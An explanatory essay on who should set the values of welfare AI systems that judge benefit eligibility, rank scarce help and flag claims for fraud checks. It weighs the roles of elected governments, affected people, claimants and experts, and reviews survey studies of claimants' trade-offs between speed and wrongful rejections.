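# Whose values should guide welfare AI when stakeholders disagree

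## What a welfare AI system decides, and who has a stake in it

A welfare AI system is software that uses statistical prediction or machine learning to help decide whether a person is eligible for benefits, who gets priority when there is not enough for everyone, or which claims staff should check for fraud and error. In machine learning, a program derives its rule from records of past cases instead of following one that an official wrote. Public agencies adopt these systems mainly because they are fast and staff time is expensive.

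People disagree about how welfare AI systems should work. Claimants (people applying for or receiving a benefit) may want something different from non-claimants (everyone else). Caseworkers, agencies and ministers have their own concerns. All of them are stakeholders, meaning anyone the system affects and anyone who pays for it, runs it or answers for it. Before asking whose wishes should win, it helps to know what the software does and where people's wishes influence it.

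### The main uses

The most direct use of welfare AI is deciding who is eligible for benefits. South Africa's social security agency launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and used automated vetting to identify who qualified. The High Court later held the system unconstitutional and invalid. The government's appeal is going to the Supreme Court of Appeal, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The obvious danger is false rejection, or refusing a benefit to someone who is entitled to it.

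Other systems rank people for scarce help. If a housing service has 100 places and 200 people who need one, it will turn half of them away however good its information is. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of choosing. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the neediest category, then the next, until the places run out. Under fixed shares, each category gets a set share of the places, and a person's chance of getting one is the number of places for their category divided by the number of people in it.

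Suppose 60 of the 200 have high need, 80 medium need and 60 low need. Strict ranking houses all 60 in the high group, gives the middle group a 50% chance (40 places left for 80 people) and gives the low group no chance. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 places would give the three groups chances of about 83%, 38% and 33%. If the budget is halved to 50 places, strict ranking cuts the high group's chance to about 83% and the middle group's to zero, while fixed shares cut everyone's chance by half. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative gap between groups' chances can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if the agency treats everyone within a category identically.

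*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) asked policymakers about two other rules a matching system could follow. One matches clients to housing in order of arrival, and the other sends clients with the same experiences to the same resources. Both sound fair, but they conflict when two people with the same history arrive a month apart and the places run out in between.

Much of the recent activity in welfare AI is in selecting claims for checks. The best-documented example is at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of the software that screens these requests.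 The software estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the risk rating or knowing that the software made the referral. The department mixes in some requests from a control group so that a referral alone does not indicate suspicion.

Welfare agencies' use of AI is set to grow. DWP is testing an AI model to help pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) says the programme the model would serve, Targeted Case Review, will reach millions of claimants in the coming years. In the United States, Michigan and Nevada use AI to look for errors in food aid cases. Amsterdam piloted a fraud-risk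 system called Smart Check but suspended it.

The characteristic mistake in this use is the wrongful flag, where the system selects someone for investigation although their claim is in order. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) includes a written answer of October 2026 in which DWP stated that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the advances model only if a staff check before payment is not a fraud investigation. The distinction may matter legally, but it probably matters less to someone waiting for rent money, so "investigation" includes such staff checks from here on.

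### Where the value choices are

Someone first has to decide whose losses the software should look for. Excluding the State Pension, DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in 2025-26, while claimants received £4.5 billion less than they were eligible for, according to *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent auditor. Most of the shortfall arose from claimants' own errors, such as not reporting that a disability had got worse. A model that scores claims for fraud does not help these people. A Targeted Case Review can find that a claimant is getting too much or too little, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, so an agency could build a model to search for both.

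Financial incentives can determine a welfare AI system's goal before anyone discusses it. Under a recent US law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more in SNAP, the federal food aid programme, will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials of eligible people, which a separate measure covers. In the Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake quotes the finance writer Michael Ryan, who says a state could improve its numbers while an eligible family still goes without grocery money.

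The data label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. For fraud, an agency's database records what officials concluded, which may be wrong. DWP counts a referral from the advances model as correct if an employee then refuses the payment, so a mistaken refusal is recorded as a success. The department also trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025 with the same title as the assessment. How much this matters depends on how accurate the past decisions were. Michigan reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations from an earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, and found that 93% involved no fraud, Blake reports. A model trained on those determinations would have flagged more innocent people like those already wrongly accused.

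*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) considers a hypothetical system that uses low income and irregular work history as inputs to identify priority cases. Both are signs of need, but an inaccurate record of either can seriously harm an applicant.

Once the goal and label are chosen, the model produces risk scores, and somebody must pick the threshold above which the system flags a case. DWP's assessment describes the two extremes. The department could check nobody, which it rules out, or demand evidence from everybody before paying, which would slow down every honest claimant. (It used to do something close to the second, by making all claimants attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance.) Choosing a threshold between these extremes requires a judgement about how many wrongful flags are worth making to catch one more fraud. Better statistics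 can show the effects of each threshold, but they can't replace that judgement.

The question remains even with a good model. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If staff would refuse 5 in every 100 requests picked at random (an invented figure), they would refuse about 15 in every 100 that the model flags. The other 85 would be wrongful flags, even if staff made no mistakes.

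The last choice is how to trade accuracy against speed. During the pandemic, DWP suspended some controls to pay new claimants promptly, and accepted that fraud and error would rise. Overpayments went from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2019-20 to 14.5% the year after, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Those errors cost the public money, but faster decisions can also harm claimants. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked Americans about AI programs that would shorten an eight-week wait by one to six weeks but produce 5 to 30% more false rejections, and found that claimants were warier of AI than non-claimants. "Faster but less accurate" is therefore an incomplete description of any system unless we also know whether its errors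 are overpayments or wrongful rejections.

### What each group stands to gain or lose

Claimants gain most from a quick, correct payment, since many apply because they have run out of money. They lose most from a false rejection. The harm from a wrongful flag is harder to estimate. DWP reports a median delay of one day for advances that the model flagged and staff then approved. In Michigan, MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. Errors also take work to correct, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that agencies should not push too much of that work onto the applicant.

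Claimants also have an interest in checks. DWP recorded new overpayments to 1.0 million Universal Credit claimants in 2024-25, worth £1.35 billion, or roughly £1,350 each. It generally tries to recover the money, so a claimant who made an honest mistake is better off if someone notices it early.

People who may claim benefits later are easy to forget because they are not claiming now. They pay taxes now and may lose a job next year, so they have a stake in both what the system costs and how it would treat them. It can also harm them even if they never apply. Dong and colleagues warn that fear of being falsely accused of fraud could put people off applying.

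Taxpayers (who include many claimants) lose when money goes to people who are not entitled to it, but they also pay for the checking. The head of the National Audit Office considers a fraud and error rate below 1% unfeasible under the current benefits system. Reaching that rate would probably require redesigning the system or adding much more intensive and costly controls, which would affect how responsive the service is. How much AI saves taxpayers is uncertain. Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the advances model had directly saved under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole prevented considerably more fraud indirectly, which is plausible but much harder to measure.

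The software may shorten caseworkers' queues and help them with difficult rules. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate. But caseworkers still bear the blame for mistakes. Michigan says the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision", yet the state has not disclosed how often its current system flags a case incorrectly, so specialists have to decide how far to trust a flag without knowing how reliable the flags are.

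Agencies have a legal duty to pay on time and in full, and auditors check how much they pay out wrongly. The National Audit Office has qualified DWP's accounts for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error, and the department now aims to reduce overpayments to 2.8% by 2028-29. Software that finds overpayments helps meet that target, but finding people who claim too little would raise spending without helping to meet it.

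Elected governments also have a stake in these systems. The British government has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31. Ministers can gain credit for savings and for quick payments. They can also lose in court, as South Africa's did, or lose the public's trust. In the British part of Dong and colleagues' research, the people who most disliked handing decisions to an AI program also tended to say that its use would lower their trust in government.

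### Preferences, interests, values and rights

"What claimants want" can mean several things, and arguments about welfare AI often slide from one to another.

A preference is what a person would choose from the options on offer. For example, a claimant prefers the AI if they would choose a decision by AI in four weeks over a decision by a caseworker in eight.

An interest is whatever makes a person's life go better, whether or not they want it. Someone whose benefit is too high because of an unreported pay rise may prefer not to be checked, but an early check is in their interest because it can catch the overpayment before the debt grows.

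Values are convictions about how things should be, for other people as well as oneself. For example, a pensioner who will never claim Universal Credit can still believe that no one should lose their income before a person has read their file.

A right is a claim that others must honour even when most people object. Someone who meets the legal conditions for a relief grant has a right to it, even if a survey shows that the public would accept a few more false rejections. Legal rights can also be narrower than interests. The National Audit Office notes that disabled people whose condition has worsened are not legally entitled to a higher payment until they report the change, however much they need the money.

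Aligning a welfare AI system with someone's values means setting its goal, label, threshold and balance of speed and error so that its decisions fit what that person believes ought to happen. The software need not hold any values itself. Researchers often measure only whether a system fits people's stated preferences, which are useful evidence of their values but not the same thing. Alignment also depends on whose values are used. A threshold that suits a taxpayer who hates waste may seem badly wrong to a claimant who has already been falsely accused.

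### An invented office

For example, a benefits office might have 1,000 applicants, all entitled to the benefit. It could process their claims in one of three ways, and whichever it chose, the applicants would all wait as long as each other.

| Process | Wait for a decision | Entitled people wrongly rejected | Entitled people paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every claim | 8 weeks | 100 | 900 |
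| AI decides every claim | 4 weeks | 150 | 850 |
| Mixed: AI may only approve, staff decide every possible refusal | 6 weeks | 100 | 900 |

Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, staff alone would reject 100 and the AI alone would reject 150, including the same 100. In a mixed process, the AI approves 850 claims but cannot refuse any, so it passes the other 150 to staff, who approve 50 and refuse 100. Real designs sometimes include a similar restriction. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed tool for ranking households for humanitarian aid, adopts a "queue-not-reject" rule as a hard constraint.

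Everyone in the example is entitled, so every refusal is a false rejection, and the example does not cover fraud or overpayment. Staff wrongly reject 10% of applicants and the AI 15%, an increase that one could report as five percentage points or as 50%. Compared with the staff process, the AI process pays 850 people four weeks sooner but refuses 50 people whom staff would have paid. The mixed process pays 900 people two weeks sooner than staff would. One hundred people get nothing under any of the three processes.

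## Deciding who has a say, and how much

Before anyone chooses between the three processes in the invented office, somebody has to decide whose opinion of them counts. A person has standing in a decision if they are entitled to have their preferences or interests counted. Standing comes in degrees, because one group may make the final decision while another may only comment.

An agency that builds software to learn what society wants must still decide who has a say. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that whoever designs such software must first settle whose views to include, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them. The software can't settle this itself because it needs the answers before it can start. Elections also depend on an earlier decision about who can vote. American women, for example, first got the vote when men,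 who already had it, voted to let them in. Designers who ignore public opinion and build in their own ethical view are also deciding who has a say, since they count only themselves.

Five answers to the question of who should decide have serious support. The elected government could decide, everyone affected could have an equal say, everyone affected could have a say in proportion to their stake, claimants could come first, or caseworkers and experts could decide.

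### The elected government

The case for leaving welfare AI to the elected government is that the country already has a fair way of settling disagreements about benefits. Adult citizens have one vote each, Parliament decides who is entitled to what, and ministers who run the system badly can lose their jobs. A consultation with 40 claimants and a charity has no comparable mandate.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, gives this view some of its best support. Himmelreich argues that the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that cause injustices. Himmelreich adds that it creates its own moral oversights and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted it, and would rather make government administration more democratic.

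The point about legitimacy applies differently to benefits, however. Coercive power is one possible justification for the burden of wide participation. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain Himmelreich's view that AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as public governance. Benefits belong to one of those sectors, so a welfare AI system does need democratic backing. The open question is whether ordinary elections supply enough of it.

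One reason to doubt majority rule is that non-claimants outnumber claimants, and could vote themselves small savings that impose large losses on claimants. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality. Being numerous is a form of power, so people in a minority that keeps losing have less power than others even though everyone has one vote.

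A defender of elections can reply that claimants are not a fixed group, since people lose and find jobs, and this year's majority includes many of next year's claimants. This argument works fairly well for jobseekers but poorly for people with lifelong disabilities, who are much closer to being a permanent minority.

Voters also can't punish officials for problems they can't see. LaCroix (2026) notes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the people an AI system affects often cannot inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its objectives. For example, Michigan's food aid system has no published error rate that voters could object to.

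### Does a threshold carry out the law or make new policy?

The government's claim to a say is strongest when it applies a law that Parliament passed, so its claim to set a threshold depends largely on whether doing so counts as applying the law.

On one view, choosing the risk score at which officials open a file is purely administrative, because the threshold changes nobody's entitlement and officials have always had to decide which files to open. The choice looks like deciding how many staff should answer the phones.

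Suppose an agency receives 1,000 requests for an advance, of which 50 are fraudulent (all these numbers are invented). At a high threshold, the system flags 100 requests, including 15 frauds, so 85 honest people face a check. At a lower threshold, it flags 300 requests, including 30 frauds, so 270 honest people face a check. Lowering the threshold therefore catches 15 more frauds and produces 185 more wrongful flags, about 12 for each additional fraud caught. A law that requires the agency to pay entitled people promptly and to prevent fraud allows both thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether catching one more fraud is worth 12 more wrongful flags.

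In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth) divide setting an AI system's norms into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. With a law like the one above, Parliament has done the first step and left the other two to whoever sets the threshold. LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science, where many argue that deciding how much error to tolerate is always partly a value judgement.

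Setting a threshold is a policy decision whenever two people who agree about the law and the facts could still disagree about where to set it. It would be an administrative task if lawmakers had fixed the acceptable ratio of errors. They sometimes do this in part, but the American penalties for SNAP payment errors, for example, still leave states to choose how many wrongful denials to risk.

This doesn't defeat the case for letting the elected government decide, since ministers routinely make policy under broadly worded laws. But a minister, or an official who answers to one, has to choose the threshold knowingly. If the threshold is just a contractor's default setting, nobody acting on the government's mandate has chosen it. Himmelreich prefers more democratic administration, which here could mean that the agency publishes the errors it expects at each threshold and the minister defends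 the chosen threshold in Parliament.

### Everyone affected, with an equal say

Elections leave out some people whom a benefits system greatly affects, such as a foreign resident who can claim benefits but not vote, or a 17-year-old whose family loses its income. The all-affected principle would include them. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) starts from the version in which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. The usual justification is autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives and, when a decision has to be collective, at least share in making it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes much of the idea's appeal to its simplicity.

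Drawing up the list of affected people is harder. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) showed that the task is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. Including everyone whom any possible decision might affect avoids this problem, but Goodin accepted that it could mean giving a say to practically everybody. For a national benefit, the list is less expansive. Almost every resident pays for the system, might need it one day or is close to someone who does, so the list looks like the electorate plus the people whom elections leave out.

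A narrower rule would give a say only to people the law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising All Subjected*, work out the most credible version of that rule and find that it still has serious problems. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

Even with a perfect list, equal votes can produce strange results. Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one, so each person loses the proposal they care about most.

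One way to fix this while keeping people equal, which Angell and Huseby attribute to Goodin and Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that concern them. A claimant could use most of theirs on benefits, and a landlord could use it on planning law. Angell and Huseby reply that this equalises votes for their own sake, without regard to what votes are for. It would be especially hard on someone who depends on the state for income, housing and care, because they would have to split their voting power between three decisions that could each ruin their life, while a healthy homeowner could put all of theirs into one.

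### Everyone affected, in proportion to their stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, replace equality of power with the principle that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is the difference that the available options make to their interests, measured by how well their life goes as a whole, not just their finances. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle someone to more power.

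Those who favor giving people power in proportion to their stakes offer three reasons. First, equal respect requires equal votes only when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put people at the mercy of others who hardly care. Second, proportional power gives people more control over their own lives. At the extreme, a person decides alone on a matter that concerns only them. Third, proportional power leads to better results.

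In a hypothetical district of 900 non-claimants and 100 claimants, a cheaper process would save each non-claimant £10 a year but cost each claimant £200 on average through delays and wrongly refused payments. With equal votes, the cheaper process wins by 900 to 100. If votes are weighted by each voter's stake, crudely measured in pounds, it loses by 20,000 to 9,000. It would still win under this weighting if the average cost to claimants were below £90.

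Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove in general that if everyone votes in their own interest and the weights match the stakes, the winning option is the one with the larger total benefit. The rule can also count losses to the worst-off more heavily. They argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because you can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. This fits welfare AI quite well. Speed and accuracy clearly both matter a great deal to a claimant who has run out of money, but it isn't at all obvious which they would give up.

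They also insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. In the invented office, 50 people would get paid by staff but not by the AI, so between those two processes they have a great deal at stake. Between the staff process and the mixed process the same 50 people have only two weeks' waiting at stake. (Nobody knows in advance who the 50 are, so before the decisions it makes more sense to say that every applicant carries some risk of being among them.)

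The weak point of proportional votes is that whoever measures people's stakes can more or less choose the winner. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves mention that older voting systems excluded people without property partly because only taxpayers supposedly had anything at stake in politics. Angell and Huseby, who also favour proportional votes, deny that more money at stake means a stronger interest, so a large taxpayer would not outweigh a poor family by paying more. But they object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of building a theory of justice into the weights, because people disagree about what justice requires and the weights would settle that disagreement before anyone had voted. They also think the idea gets some cases wrong, because a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects could outweigh a better-off person whose plans depend on it.

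Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is more persuasive as a rough guide than as an exact formula, and they don't present it as an exact one. An agency can't calculate that one claimant's stake is 23 times a taxpayer's, but it can notice that a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults gives most of the weight to people who will never be noticeably affected by the result.

### Claimants first

Some people would go further and let those most affected by a system block it. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups of affected people to hold real decision-making power, which they say would require being able to refuse the system altogether. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that communities should help set an AI system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, rather than only being able to contest its decisions afterwards.

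The best reason to single out claimants is that they can't go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. Whether this coerces the user depends on how easily they can buy meat some other way. If they can use another assistant or walk to the shop, the refusal coerces them no more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. But a person with no income has only one government to claim benefits from. Maas and Moreno Inglés think people in digital societies are in a similar position with AI in general. That is debatable, but it is hard to deny that benefit claimants are in this position.

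On the other hand, claimants don't pay most of the cost of welfare, and a few of them commit fraud. If claimants set the checks on their own payments, they might well check too little, and taxpayers could fairly complain.

This objection is much stronger for fraud checks than for delays and false rejections. Everyone in the invented office is entitled to the benefit. Taxpayers would save money if the AI wrongly refused 50 more people, but it is hard to see why keeping money the state owes to someone else should give them a say. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable all-affected principle filters out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, and an interest in not paying entitled people probably counts as one. That leaves the taxpayers' legitimate interest in the cost of staff time.

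Claimants have a good case for having close to the final say on how much accuracy to trade for speed, but a weaker case for controlling fraud checks. The two decisions are hard to separate in practice, because a stricter setting often prevents some wrongful payments but causes more false rejections. Claimants' priority can't be absolute when one setting does both.

### Caseworkers and experts

A caseworker who has handled thousands of claims knows things that a survey won't reveal. They may know that a missing tenancy agreement usually means an informal landlord, or that a certain employer always reports wages late. A statistician knows how many errors each threshold will produce. Most voters and claimants lack both kinds of knowledge, which is a reason to let the people who understand the system run it.

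Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should have more influence only by persuading the people who decide. They argue that experts can better judge whether a method will achieve a goal, but don't necessarily understand other people's interests better and have no right to represent them. Caseworkers do have their own stake in their workload and in who is blamed for errors, so on a proportional view they should have a say as affected people.

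Steingrüber and Baum take the argument for experts more seriously, and have in mind experts on ethics as well as on facts. They observe that reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so nobody can justify imposing a system's norms by proving them correct. Supporters of democracy hope to justify imposing them on the grounds that everyone affected had a say. For that to favour voters over experts, supporters of democracy have to show that AI can coerce people through the values it follows, that this would be wrong without further justification, that a democratic procedure provides that justification, and that experts can't.

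The last two are the hardest to show. A democratic procedure also rests on values, such as the equality of votes, which some people may reasonably reject. Experts can use decision rules designed for moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, they list the rival moral views, estimate how likely each is to be right, score every option under each view, and choose the option with the highest weighted score. A committee could set a fraud threshold this way, but someone has to pick the probabilities and make the scores comparable. A claimant whose payment is late because of the committee's numbers may find them no easier to accept than a minister's opinion.

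Supporters of wide participation sometimes appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be right. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could hold such a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer to find. There is one when a panel of caseworkers decides whether a document is forged, but there may not be one when a panel decides how many wrongful flags are acceptable.

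Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, raises a different objection to rule by experts, which is that even if they chose well, it would deny a people the chance to achieve something moral together. This may be true of a country's decision to have a relief grant at all, but it seems a stretch to apply it to the setting on a document check.

### Three groups that are hard to place

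Dong and colleagues warn that fear of a false accusation could put people off applying. Those people don't appear in the agency's records, and caseworkers never meet them. They can vote, but election results won't show why they didn't apply. Giving priority to claimants does nothing for them, because they never become claimants. It also gives the agency a bad incentive, since a system that frightens more people off leaves fewer claimants to object to it.

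Goodin's broad reading of the all-affected principle includes people who were too worried to apply, since it covers anyone the system might affect. On a proportional view they have a very large stake, because someone who never applies loses the whole benefit. Neither principle provides a way to hear from them. Seth Baum discusses proxies, who try to describe the views of someone who isn't available to ask. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a person's share of power to whichever trustee is most likely to take proper account of that person's interests. Welfare advisers are plausible candidates for either role. But both ideas are mainly for those who can't speak for themselves, such as future generations. People who were too worried to apply can, so it would be better to find some of them and ask.

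Taxpayers who never claim pose the opposite problem, because elections already represent them well. How much extra say they should have depends on the decision. DWP's overpayments come to a few hundred pounds a year for each of Britain's tens of millions of taxpayers, so they have a real stake in how much checking goes on overall. The advances model's direct savings come to only a few pence per taxpayer per year. An average advance is about £570, so one mistaken refusal costs one person more than the model saves thousands of taxpayers in a year. (The department believes that its controls also deter fraud, which would increase the taxpayers' share.)

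It's also hard to know who these taxpayers are. Few people of working age can be certain they will never claim, so the benefit works partly as insurance for them. A pensioner can be certain, but may still care how the system treats people. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, this concern doesn't increase the pensioner's stake, though he or she is free to persuade others.

The most serious difficulty with putting claimants first is that they disagree with one another, and telling an agency to follow their wishes doesn't help when they are evenly split. An applicant with savings might wait eight weeks to reduce the risk of a false rejection, while one who owes rent on Friday would take the AI's decision in four weeks. LaCroix observes that the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks quickly as a system serves more people.

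An elected government or a panel of experts can at least make a decision. Equal votes among claimants would also produce one, but it would override the losing side. Weighting votes in proportion to each claimant's stake improves on this a little, because stakes differ. Someone with no savings has more to lose from delay, and someone with an unusual work history may have more to lose from an inaccurate system.

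Stakeholders sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Applicants to the invented office who care only about waiting times and false rejections would all prefer the mixed process to the staff process, because it rejects the same people and answers two weeks sooner. They then need to decide only between the mixed process and the AI process. An agency could also let each person choose, which would make the system less coercive in Steingrüber and Baum's sense. But the choice has to be a real one, and an eight-week wait for a human decision is not much of an alternative for a person who can't buy food.

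### Splitting the decision

None of the five answers works well for an entire welfare AI system, but a system does not have to rely on only one. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone, and they describe ways to combine them. Experts could handle some kinds of cases and the public others, or affected people could list the considerations that matter and experts could add any they missed.

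For benefits, the arguments above point to a fairly clear division of decisions. Parliament should decide who is entitled and how much to spend, because those questions affect everyone, and more equally than the others do. Claimants, together with people who could claim but don't, should have most of the say over how to trade speed against accuracy wherever errors mainly harm entitled people. A fraud threshold affects both public money and honest claimants, so a minister should choose it openly and give claimants' views far more weight than a headcount would. Caseworkers and statisticians should supply the facts for all of these decisions, and should also have a say over changes to caseworkers' jobs.

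In practice, only the elected government has the legal power to adopt this split. In that limited sense the government comes first whichever theory is right, much as men had to vote for women's suffrage before women could vote. Himmelreich's worry about the burden of participation also applies, since a small change to a form doesn't justify months of meetings with claimants. Agreement on who decides also won't make a system's data accurate or its errors visible, a point LaCroix makes about fair procedures in general.

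Before surveying anyone, the agency should announce which group's answers will decide each question. Otherwise it can wait for the results and pick the group that agrees with it.

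## Measuring what claimants and others want

After an agency announces whose answers will decide a question, it has to find out what those people want. Few of them will have considered how many false rejections they would accept for a shorter wait, so a survey's wording and answer options can easily shape the result.

Dong and colleagues have studied this trade-off most directly, in three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

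| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) | 800 (50% claimants) |
| Choice | A public servant or an AI program | A public servant or an AI program | One of two AI programs |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the AI saves | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
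| Extra false rejections by the AI | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |
| Extra false rejections that cancel out a speed gain | 2.4 points per week | 5 points per week | 0.2% per 1% off the wait |

### A public servant or an AI program

Participants in the first experiment saw 36 imaginary AI programs, one for each combination of six speeds and six error rates. They rated each on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The British experiment worked the same way, with 20 programs that would handle Universal Credit. About half the participants in each experiment gave their own view, and the rest tried to answer as the other group would.

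People preferred faster decisions and fewer errors. The researchers compared the two by calculating how much each changed people's support for the AI. In the American data, shortening the wait by a week raised support enough to offset a 2.4-percentage-point increase in false rejections. In Britain, where the starting wait was half as long, it offset a 5-point increase.

These exchange rates describe how people rank AI programs against each other and don't show that anyone would choose an AI over a person. British participants leaned slightly towards the public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate, with an average rating of 45.4.

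Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the American experiment and 5.7 in the British one. The American gap was widest, at about 13 points, for programs that were only a little faster and a little less accurate than staff. But claimants gave lower average ratings than non-claimants to all 36 American programs and all 20 British ones. This suggests that the two groups disagree partly about using AI at all, and an agency can't resolve that by adjusting the AI's speed or error rate.

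Still, a gap of 6 points on a 100-point scale is modest, and an agency can infer little about what someone wants from whether they claim benefits. British participants' ratings of the AI that matched staff had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 28.7, about five times the gap between the groups. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant would be less keen on the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time. The researchers had also predicted that the British participants would fall into types with different patterns of answers, but the data didn't clearly support any particular number of types.

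In Britain, the researchers told some participants that a claimant who was unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed it, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who heard nothing about appeals. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that adding an appeal will win people over to a less accurate system. (People may need a right of appeal whether or not it changes their opinion of the AI.)

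British participants' trust in the government depended more on the AI's errors than on its speed, so quick payments may not make up for wrong refusals.

### Guessing what the other group wants

Perspective-taking means estimating what another group would prefer. Officials do this whenever they design a system for claimants without asking them, and the experiments indicate that officials may do it badly.

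In the first experiment, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. Only 95 claimants made these guesses, so their true error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.2 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them.

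The British experiment provides stronger evidence. It had roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, and the researchers paid 3p for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' by 0.9 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Non-claimants who had received other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not noticeably more accurate.

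Non-claimants barely adjusted for the difference between their own views and those of claimants. In the American experiment, their own ratings were 5.9 points above claimants' ratings, and their guesses about claimants were 6.4 points above. On average, they attributed their own opinion to claimants. In Britain, where the two groups were 5.7 points apart, non-claimants' guesses moved about 1.5 points from their own views toward those of claimants, while claimants' guesses moved about 4.8 points toward those of non-claimants. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) called an earlier version of the paper *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, after the common tendency to assume that other people think as we do.

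The guesses also show that question wording can't account for most of the gap between the groups. Claimants giving their own view read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read about someone else in their city. Anyone might be more cautious about their own application than a stranger's, but non-claimants who had to imagine applying themselves still gave higher ratings than real claimants.

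It is unclear how much the payment helped. Both groups guessed better in Britain than in America, but the country, the benefit and the range of programs also differed. A participant could earn at most 60p for 20 good guesses, a weak incentive compared with an official's reasons to get it right. But an official who never sees claimants' real answers can't learn from mistakes.

### Choosing between two AI programs

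In the third experiment, participants picked one of two AI programs in each of 30 pairs. The researchers calculated how much each level of speed and error changed the chance that people would choose a program, compared with a program that matched staff on that measure.

Claimants were 58 percentage points less likely to choose a program that made 50% more false rejections, and non-claimants were 64 points less likely. Halving the wait made claimants 11 points more likely to choose a program and non-claimants 19 points more likely. Across all levels of speed and accuracy, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy about 9% less weight.

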